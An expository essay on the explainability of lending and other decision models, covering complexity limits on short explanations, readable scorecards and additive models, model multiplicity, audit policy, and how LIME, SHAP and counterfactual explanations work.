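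Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then f and g disagree on at least one input. (Rao adds a small constant margin, which the proof does not need.) If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. That program would then be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

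### Counting the possible lending rules

The lender described earlier asks 20 yes-or-no questions, so it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applicants. A decision rule approves or refuses each of them, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible rules. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits, and each computes at most one rule, so almost no rule has an exact explanation that short. A hundred bits is only about 12 typed characters, but allowing a full page changes little. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at eight bits each, and fewer than one rule in 2 to the power 1,000,000 has an exact explanation of that length.

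Most of these rules do not have a good approximate explanation either. If someone picks a rule at random, any given short program will agree with it for about half the applicants. Agreement for three quarters of them is so unlikely that almost certainly no program of up to about 189,000 bits will achieve it. Rao wrongly claims that this holds for nearly any length up to the full million bits. A program of about 630,000 bits can store the right verdicts for 60% of the applicants and refuse everyone else. It will be wrong for about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the total, which is less than the quarter that Rao gives as the minimum.

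### The regulatory impossibility result

Rao derives from the gap theorem that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao assumes that people can understand programs only up to some length. If the law does not limit capability, some models will have a K above that length, so every explanation of them that people can understand will contain some error. Rao asserts that this error stops being negligible as the gap between the two lengths grows.

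That last step does not follow. Rao bases it on a theorem that the worst error is at least as large as the smallest possible change in a single output. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, the explanation must get at least one decision wrong, whether the gap is ten bits or ten million. But an estimated probability of default can take any value between 0 and 1, so it has no smallest change and the theorem sets no minimum error.

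A short explanation can have a small average error even when the full model is complex, as with a model that combines a simple rule with arbitrary exceptions. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income and approves everyone else, but reverses the decision for 10,000 of the 1,048,576 possible applicants, chosen at random. There are about 2 to the power 81,000 ways to choose them, so the full model takes about 80,000 bits to state, or eight for each exception. The rule alone takes a few hundred bits at most, yet it is wrong for only 0.95% of applicants if all possible applicants are equally likely.

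The gap can also widen without this error increasing. Ten more questions would multiply the number of possible applicants by 1,024. If the number of exceptions grew by the same factor, the full model would take more than 80 million bits, and the one-line rule would still be wrong for 0.95% of applicants.

Rao's result holds in a narrower form. A law that permits every model also permits a rule picked at random, and for almost every such rule, any explanation short enough to read is wrong about at least a quarter of applicants. A regulator therefore cannot promise a short and accurate explanation of every conceivable model. It may still be able to expect one for the models that banks use, depending on which applicants the explanations get wrong and what kind of rules networks learn.

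### Where the errors fall

Some combinations of answers are impossible for a real applicant. If one question asks whether the applicant is under 25 and another whether the applicant is over 60, nobody can truthfully answer yes to both, which rules out a quarter of the 1,048,576 combinations. If all 10,000 exceptions were among those, the one-line rule would be right for every real applicant. This case also refutes Rao's claim that an explanation simpler than the model always has an average error above zero. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an article in the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans and may differ from its explanation only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce. The article warns that such an explanation may become misleading when a hospital starts to treat different patients or buys a new kind of sensor.

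The exceptions could also be concentrated among people who actually apply. Suppose all 10,000 are among the 16,384 possible applicants who give the same answers to six of the questions, such as tenants under 25 who have just arrived from abroad and have no credit history, savings or permanent job. The one-line rule would then be wrong for 61% of that group, though still right for 99% of all possible applicants. If the group made up a tenth of next year's applicants, the rule's overall error rate would rise to about 6%.

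Li (2026) proves a general version of this in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. If an explanation has an average excess error of δ on some group, and a share λ of the population shifts towards that group, the overall excess error is at least λδ minus the small difference that existed before the shift. Li measures explanations against the true pattern in the data rather than against a network, but the arithmetic is the same.

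### The rules that networks learn

Training does not pick rules at random. The weights of the lender's network take up 32 bits each and 393,632 bits in total. Networks of this design can therefore compute at most 2 to the power 393,632 rules, a tiny fraction of those possible.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that networks strongly favour simple rules. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule the network computed each time. Even in a version designed to favour simplicity less, they estimated that the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random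 among all the rules that fit the first 64 does no better than chance on the rest. The networks with the stronger preference for simplicity did much better than chance when the true rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

This makes a learned credit model more likely to resemble a simple rule with exceptions than a random table, but it does not prove that the rule is short enough to read. Seven inputs are far fewer than most lenders use. Mingard and colleagues also measured simplicity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of outputs, so a loan officer might not find the same rules simple.

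There is little direct evidence on how explanations lengthen as models grow. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) measured how much natural-language explanation was needed to convey a formula fitted to data. Larger formulas needed only slightly longer explanations (correlation 0.28), but the formulas had 3 to 17 components, so the result may not extend to networks with thousands of weights. On one dataset, some formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of attempts to explain formulas from that dataset succeeded. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a model that fits its data poorly.

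Length is also an imperfect measure of how hard something is to understand. A short program can compute the digits of pi, but nobody can tell the millionth digit just by reading the program. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) therefore treats shortness as necessary but not sufficient for a readable explanation.

### Explaining a single decision

Since a complete explanation may be too long, a bank might explain only how the network treats applicants similar to the one it refused. Rao argues that such local explanations can be very short if the model is smooth, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the network uses 20 amounts in euros, its default estimate changes by at most one percentage point per €1,000 of distance, and an error of two points is acceptable. The refused applicant's estimate is then accurate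 enough for everyone within €2,000 of them. This part of the proof is sound, although the explanation consists only of that estimate.

For a wider neighbourhood, Rao divides the space into small regions and gives each a constant value. If r is the radius of the neighbourhood, δ the acceptable error and d the number of inputs, the number of regions is on the order of (Lr/δ)ᵈ. At a radius of €4,000, with 20 inputs, that is about 2²⁰, or a million regions, and the program has to contain a value for each. But Rao counts only the bits needed to state r, δ and L, and concludes that the program's length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof therefore fails once r exceeds δ/L. The conclusion also cannot hold in general, because a large enough neighbourhood includes every applicant, which makes the local explanation a complete one.

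For a given length, the best explanation of a small region is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole model. Rao presents the theorem as a reason why LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain one decision at a time, can be practical, but the valid part of the proof supports this only for very small neighbourhoods.

Suzuki and Wang's theorem also covers explanations of a single input, and it does not require the model to be smooth. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate from it, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to each possible output. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for the input x. With the explanation in hand, a person needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) further bits to specify y. The explanation and these bits together describe y, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest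 description given x, written C(y|x). Leaving out some smaller terms, this gives:

length of explanation − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x)

A good model gives correct outputs a high probability, which makes the second term small. If the correct outputs are complex, the explanation must be long. For a page of generated text, the minimum could be thousands of bits. For a loan decision, the theorem sets no useful minimum, because "approve" or "refuse" takes about one bit to state. Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. Their theorem supports that advice for systems that write long texts or draw images, but not for a lender's network. It also covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not establish how much error a shorter one must contain.

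### What a rule-maker can require

These limits apply to explanations that could be used in place of the model. A statement about one aspect of a model, such as the level of debt at which the network would have approved a refused applicant, can be short and exactly true, however complex the model is. It leaves most of the model's behaviour undescribed, but a person can ask further questions. Weld and Bansal recommend explanation systems that allow such follow-up, where a user could, for example, ask for more detail about only women over 50. An inspector could collect many accurate answers without having a short account of the whole model.

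Rao is right that many models could not satisfy a law requiring "full explainability" with no error allowed. But Article 13 of the AI Act, where Rao also suspects a contradiction, requires only that systems be "sufficiently transparent". That wording allows some error, though it does not specify how much.

A workable rule has to specify how much error it allows and which inputs it covers. Rao proposes that regulators set both for each purpose, along with the acceptable kinds of explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly defines an explanation as a simple model that agrees closely with the black box on a stated region of inputs. For the lender, a rule could require a one-page summary to give the same verdict as the network for at least 98% of last year's salaried applicants for loans under €10,000, and for at least 95% of those in each age group. An inspector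 could check this by applying the summary and the network to the same files and counting the disagreements. The requirement for each age group matters because a high overall figure can hide a group for which the summary is usually wrong. The lender would also have to repeat the test when its mix of applicants changes.

The right figure will differ between uses. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) cautions that its measure of the gap between a model's explanations and those of a simplified version cannot be compared across datasets without adjustment. If no readable explanation meets the figure, the regulator can restrict the model, tolerate more error, or accept an explanation that people cannot read. The regulator cannot calculate in advance which models will require this choice, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. For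 the same reason, a bank's failure to find a short and accurate explanation does not show that none exists.

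## Requiring a model simple enough to read

A regulator can require a model that people can read directly instead of accepting an approximate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for such models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends largely on how much it reduces accuracy, which varies with the kind of data.

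### Scorecards, rules and additive models

A scorecard adds up whole-number points. Suppose the lender replaces its network with this one:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Debts above 40% of income | 2 |
| A missed payment in the past year | 2 |
| Less than two years at the present address | 1 |
| More than five years in the present job | −1 |

The lender converts the total s into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e⁴⁻ˢ). A total of 0 gives 1.8%, 1 gives 4.7%, 2 gives 11.9% and 3 gives 26.9%. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 8%, so it refuses anyone with a total of 2 or more.

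One applicant has debts of 48% of income and no missed payments. She moved into her flat eighteen months ago and started her job last year. She scores 3, and the lender refuses. It can tell her that her debts added two points and her recent move one, and that with debts of 40% or less she would have got the loan. She can check this by hand. A reader can also predict that people who have just arrived from abroad and started a new job will begin with one point, so the lender will approve them unless they have high debts or a missed payment. Because each factor has its own points, the lender can use either of the methods in the CFPB's commentary to pick its principal reasons.

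The card justifies the refusal only by showing how the lender reached it. It does not establish that moving house makes people default.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the reader follows from the top until one applies. A decision tree branches, and each applicant ends up in one final group, or leaf. Programs that build these models one condition at a time may use 200 conditions where five would do, so newer programs search for the model that minimises

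share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules or leaves

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Programs for scorecards work similarly: they penalize each item and limit points to whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10. These searches are hard in theory, but Rudin reports that one program found the best rule list for a Florida dataset in under a minute.

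A decision made by a long model can still have a short explanation. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past loans". Any condition that a refused applicant met is an exact and sufficient reason for the refusal, so she needs to see only one, but the inspector has to read all the conditions.

A generalized additive model replaces points with curves:

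g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here y is the estimated probability of default, g converts it to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve fitted to the data for one input. A scorecard is a crude version in which every curve is a series of steps. The reader can plot the curve for debts and see how much each level adds to the log-odds. That amount is the same at every income, which makes the model readable but also limits it. Developers can relax this limit by adding terms for pairs of inputs, f_ij(x_i, x_j), which a reader can view as contour maps. A model with 20 inputs then has 20 curves and up to 190 maps.

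The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, can include such pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps it learns are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know of the field. Koike's alternative limits each map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs.

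### Rudin's argument and the recidivism rule list

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs already have a meaning, as income and debts do. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved performance significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to create and explain black-box models. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the contest's data, and an additive model from her group won a prize.

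Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. A program called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a rival model that fits in two sentences. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

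*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares CORELS rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets.

This comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may appear. Experts designed COMPAS rather than training it on data, and Rudin herself believes people could read it if its owner published it. The rule list therefore matched the accuracy of a secret questionnaire, and CORELS had the advantage of learning from the same county's records. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time and wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people. Being able to read the three rules lets anyone trace that disparity but does not remove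 it.

The rule list has practical advantages too. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge can also see that the rule list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh that separately. COMPAS ignores it as well, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Her remaining argument is that any simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, which is an informal version of Rao's theorem.

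Rudin proposes two rules. The first would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The second would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An inspector could check that figure, but a company that prefers its black box has little reason to look hard for a good readable model. Rudin observes that researchers tend to tune rival methods poorly to make their own look better. The second rule would therefore work better if an independent team could repeat the search on the company's data.

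### The accuracy gap on tables of data

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Rudin on tabular data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested an additive model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. An earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which they summarise, found additive models competitive with five black boxes on 20 datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the EBM had a better average rank on one collection of datasets than XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, though some gap to the black boxes remained.

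Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out, but they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. The best black boxes have also improved. *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on 51 datasets, and the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, won 95% of its comparisons with other methods. A readable model that equals XGBoost may therefore fall short of the best black box. Win rates don't show the size of the difference, though, and a very small one may not matter to a lender.

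Some models in these comparisons are readable only in principle. The additive model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has a map for every pair of inputs, so a lender with 20 inputs would have to study 190 maps. They also found that some of its curves and maps had pronounced features where there were no data.

A lender would also have to try several readable models to find the best one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only readable methods, on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably indicate which method would do best. The sparsest models took much longer to train.

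Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested models on cases unlike those in their training data, which is the bank's worry about a recession. They removed a region from each dataset, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's fit deteriorated less than that of LightGBM, another program that adds up small decision trees. The average advantage was 0.25 in R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, but two datasets account for most of that, and the median was 0.12. In these tests, the relation between inputs and outcome was the same in the missing region as elsewhere. In a recession that relation changes, because the same applicant becomes more likely to default, and a curve fitted to good years does not reflect the change.

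### Why images and language resist

A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. If the camera moves slightly, almost all of them change, even though the picture still shows the same object. A scorecard that assigned points to individual pixels would therefore be easy to calculate but would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision.

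Words have meanings of their own, but they also change the meaning of the words around them. Suppose an additive model scores sentences in a loan file by adding up points for each word. "Missed a payment" should count against the applicant and "made a payment" in her favour, so "missed" must get a worse score than "made". Putting "never" in front should reverse the order. But "never" adds the same amount to both sentences, so the model still ranks "never missed a payment" below "never made a payment". Adding a term for each pair of words would correct this case, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many meanings depend on more than two words.

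Researchers have therefore tried to make part of the network readable. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training photographs. It might match the head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it bases its answer on a weighted sum of these similarities. So far such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The sum is readable, but the network still computes each similarity in its opaque layers, so a reader can see that it rated two throats as similar but not why.

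A concept bottleneck makes the network first estimate features that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the species from those estimates alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues found that their best version misidentified about 20% of birds, compared with about 18% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A doctor can correct a wrong concept estimate and see the prediction change. But somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and the concept estimates may contain hidden information about other things if developers train both stages together.

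The measured disadvantage of readable models is much larger for language. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had few connections to trace. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The disadvantage is smaller for networks that work with tables of data. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network that expresses its internal activity as a limited set of features. In most cases, it performed as well as black-box models or slightly worse.

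### Equally good models that disagree

Many models may fit the lender's records about equally well and yet disagree about individual applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model whose error is close to the lowest:

R(ε) = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the error rate of model f, f* is the most accurate model, and ε is the tolerated difference.

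Two equally accurate models can still disagree about many people. When they give different yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can be at most the sum of their error rates. Two rule lists that are each right 66.5% of the time could disagree about up to 67% of people.

Measured rates are lower but still substantial. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) examined simple linear models on the Florida recidivism data. One model only 1% less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equivalent models the researchers chose.

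Rudin conjectures that accurate, readable models should be common because of multiplicity. If the data allow a large and varied set of good models, she reasons, the set probably includes a simple one, and experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them.

Multiplicity can also hurt an applicant, because the decision may depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender uses. Suppose a second scorecard, as accurate as the first, gives a point for a newly opened bank account instead of a recent move. A man with high debts, a recent move, a long-held job and no new bank account would score 2 on the first card and be refused, but score 1 on the second and be approved. A lender using the first card could give him the exact reasons for its refusal, but those reasons would not show that the evidence required the refusal, which may give him a ground for contesting it. A regulator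 could at least require the lender to record which alternative models it considered and why it chose the one it used.

### Whether readers catch the mistakes

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that staff who understand a system can recognise and override its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested similar assumptions in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its result. For each apartment, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

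In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's output, so readability did make the model more predictable. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices reduced to a tenth, had the same result.

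Too much information seems to have been the cause. In the first two experiments, the eight-input formula was harder to predict than any other model, including the black boxes. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two had. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

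The participants were members of the public with no training and no money at stake in the sale, so loan officers might do better. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* is a useful check on the result because it used a different task. In that 2020 experiment, people had to pick the more accurate of two models, and the number of inputs made no detectable difference.

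Neither experiment tested an inspector who has a week to study the whole model. An inspector with that much time could notice the $350,000 per bathroom, consider how this would affect a small apartment with three bathrooms, and find the fault before any buyer did. Readable models may therefore help inspectors more than staff who handle one case after another. For those staff, a warning that a case is unusual may be more useful than the formula.

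### Applicants who learn the rules

If the lender publishes its scorecard, applicants can change their answers. The man in the earlier example, with high debts, a recent move and a long-held job, scores 2 on the first card, so the lender refuses him. If he gives his parents' address, where he has not lived for years, he scores 1 and gets the loan, but he is no more likely to repay it.

Suppose 500 honest applicants score 1 and default at the predicted rate of 4.7%, and 200 people who should have scored 2 join them by giving a false address. The newcomers still default at 11.9%, so the rate for the whole group rises to 6.8%. The card was accurate for the population that supplied its data, but publishing it changed who scores 1. When the lender refits the card, an address will be less predictive, so honest long-term residents will benefit less from theirs.

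Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This holds for some items, such as debt, because an applicant who pays off debts to pass the 40% line has probably become a safer borrower. But Rudin also notes that models built purely for prediction need not reflect what causes the outcome, and people can change an item that is merely correlated with repayment without becoming more likely to repay. The lender could verify addresses, or drop items that are easy to fake and accept some loss of accuracy. Keeping the model secret offers only partial protection, because the reasons lenders must give for refusals reveal parts of it.

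### When to restrict and when to audit

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask when a regulator should require a simple model and when it should allow a complex one and audit it. In their theory, the regulator can understand only a short summary of a complex model, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. If the regulator requires a simple model, the lender may use only a linear model with a few variables, and the regulator controls that model completely. If the regulator allows a complex model, the lender may use any model whose summary has the coefficients the regulator sets, and may choose everything else to suit itself.

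Let f be the lender's ideal score and f_R the regulator's. The audit is better for the regulator if and only if

min over β of E[(f − f_R − x_A·β)²] < min over β of E[(f_R − x_S·β)²]

Here x_A stands for the variables in the audit summary, x_S for those in the simple model, β for the coefficients and E for the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the audit misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model cannot express. Restricting the lender to a simple model is therefore justified when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple model can closely match the regulator's ideal score.

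Suppose the lender and the regulator disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which suggest a safe borrower in good times and a risky one in a recession. An audit of how the model treats that variable can resolve that disagreement, while a ban on complex models would also discard everything useful the model had learned about other variables. Under the theory, neither policy is needed if the regulator only cares about a different mix of applicants, because a fully flexible model is already right for every type of applicant. This conclusion assumes unlimited data, which no lender has.

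Blattner and colleagues then tried both policies on about 300,000 American credit files, with 518 variables. The complex model used boosted trees, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. The "general" audit summary used the variables that best predict repayment, and the "targeted" summary used those that best predict group membership.

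| Lender's model | Approval gap between groups (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.103 |

With either audit, the complex model was more accurate than the simple model the lender would choose, and its approvals were more equal. An audit therefore works better when the regulator knows what to look for.

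The result depends heavily on what counts as simple. Five variables out of 518 is a severe limit, and an additive model or a good scorecard with more inputs might have lost much less accuracy. The comparison is a good argument against very crude models, but it does not settle the choice between boosted trees and an EBM. The audit also serves only the regulator, so a refused applicant would still need reasons from another source.

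### Firms that choose to be opaque

Blattner and colleagues take it for granted that the regulator can obtain a correct summary. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, consider a firm that can decide how easy its algorithm is to understand. The firm chooses a level of explainability x and a probability p that its algorithm complies with the law, so as to minimise

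C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p)·m·η(x)·F

C is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as x rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the frequency of audits m, the chance η that an audit detects the misconduct, and the fine F.

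Explainability thus helps both the firm to comply and the auditor to detect misconduct. Suppose misconduct has a 10% chance, the regulator audits one firm in five, and the fine is €10 million. If a more readable model raises the chance that an audit detects misconduct from 30% to 80%, the expected fine rises by €100,000. If the readable model saves the firm only €60,000 in internal checks, the firm is better off with the opaque one. Lambin and Raizonville find that when this effect is strong, the threat of audits can make firms choose less explainable models than they would without audits.

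If each firm's level of explainability is published, a regulator may audit readable models less because their makers are more likely to comply, or more because an audit is more likely to detect any violation. The second response, which Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism, discourages firms from making their models readable. They suggest that the legislature could prevent it by changing the objective it gives the regulator. They also expect that firms would invest much more in explainability if required to prove their own compliance.

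Lambin and Raizonville's model contains no data on real firms. To support the claim that the most accurate algorithms are the least explainable, they rely partly on a chart from the American defence research agency's programme on explainable AI. Rudin had dismissed an earlier version of that chart as fictional. But their main result does not depend on the claim. If readable models are almost as accurate as opaque ones, a firm would lose little by switching to a readable model, but it may still prefer opacity to avoid fines.

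Where audits would lead firms to use opaque models, Lambin and Raizonville recommend either no audits or a minimum standard of explainability. They acknowledge that a regulator would first have to define and measure explainability. This is easier if the rule limits a scorecard to ten items than if it requires a network to be "sufficiently" explainable.

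## Explanations produced after the decision

A lender that keeps its network can explain each decision afterwards. The three best-known procedures for this are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three can work by running the network on altered versions of the applicant's data and recording how the output changes, so the lender does not need to understand the weights. But each gives different information about the decision, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

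### LIME: a straight line near one applicant

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, replaces the network with a linear formula that only has to hold near one applicant. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the steps. The program invents applicants at random in a region around the real one, runs the network f on each of them, and fits a linear regression to the outputs:

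g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d·z_d

Here z is an invented applicant with d inputs. The program chooses the weights w that minimize the average of (g(z) − f(z))², and these weights are the explanation. The minimized average measures fidelity within the region, and a smaller value means that g fits f more closely there.

The size of the sampled region can change the explanation. Suppose a refused applicant has debts of 48% of income. For people like her, the network estimates a 12% risk of default if debts exceed 40% of income and a 5% risk otherwise, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. If the program samples debts between 44% and 52%, every invented applicant gets the same 12%, so debts receive a weight of zero. If it samples evenly between 33% and 63%, debts receive a weight of about 0.25, so the estimate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each extra point of debt. According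 to the fitted line, cutting her debts to 39% would lower her estimate to 8.1%, still just above the lender's limit, but the network would estimate 5% and the lender would approve her.

Because the program samples at random, the explanation also varies between runs on the same applicant and the same network. With 100 invented applicants in the wider region, about 19 runs in 20 would give debts a weight between 0.20 and 0.30. If another input had a weight of 0.23, it would rank above debts in some runs, changing the applicant's "main reason". A lender can reduce this variation by using more samples, or make the result repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but neither step helps to choose the region.

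### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP starts from the difference between an applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the credit of input j as

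φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The number of inputs is n, and v(S) is the program's expected score given only the values of the inputs in S. The fraction makes φ_j the average amount that j adds to the expected score when inputs are added one at a time, across all possible orders.

A hypothetical program scores loan applications using income and payment history, and a higher score is better. The score is 0.40 with neither input, 0.50 with income only, 0.60 with payment history only and 0.90 with both.

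| Order | Income adds | Payment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| History first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The credits add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.90 and 0.40. But removing income lowers the score by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60, although income's credit is only 0.20. If approval requires 0.65, then without the income figure the lender would have refused the applicant. Someone who subtracts the credit from the score gets 0.70 and wrongly concludes that the applicant would have passed.

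The credit assigned to each input is misleading here because income and payment history reinforce each other. Separately they add 0.10 and 0.20, but together they add 0.50, and the formula gives each of them half of the extra 0.20. Any method that assigns one number to each input and requires the numbers to add up must divide that extra amount somehow. The credit also does not show what would happen if the applicant's income were €3,000 lower, because it measures the effect of not knowing the income, which differs from the effect of changing it.

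With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets S, so programs usually estimate the credits from a sample. They also need a rule for replacing "unknown" inputs, because the network cannot run with missing values. One option is to fill in payment histories from randomly chosen applicants, but this can produce combinations of inputs that no real person could have. Another is to use only applicants with similar incomes, but then an input that the network does not use can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the network does use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which completely irrelevant inputs received large credits in this way.

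On a scorecard, if SHAP replaces omitted factors with values from random applicants, it assigns each factor the applicant's points for that factor minus the average across all applicants. This is one of the two methods in the CFPB's commentary for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender could therefore defend SHAP as an extension of that method to neural networks, although the values lose this simple meaning when inputs interact.

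### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have received the other decision. The program searches for an x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

The scorecard in the previous section would have given the woman the loan if her debts had been 40% of her income. It would also have done so with her actual debts if she had two years at her address and more than five years in her job. Which alternative is nearer depends on how the distance formula weighs a year against a percentage point of debt, and the data don't determine that weighting. Most programs also search by trial and error, so the alternative they find is near but may not be the nearest.

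Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once, and the CJEU accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that information of this kind could be enough. A counterfactual is less dependable as advice, because it assumes that nothing else changes, which is rarely true of people's circumstances. If the applicant pays off her debts from her savings, a network that also counts savings may refuse her again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses proposals to replace the nearest alternative with the sequence of actions that takes the least effort, accounting for how each action affects the other inputs. That requires a causal model of people's finances, which the lender's network does not contain.

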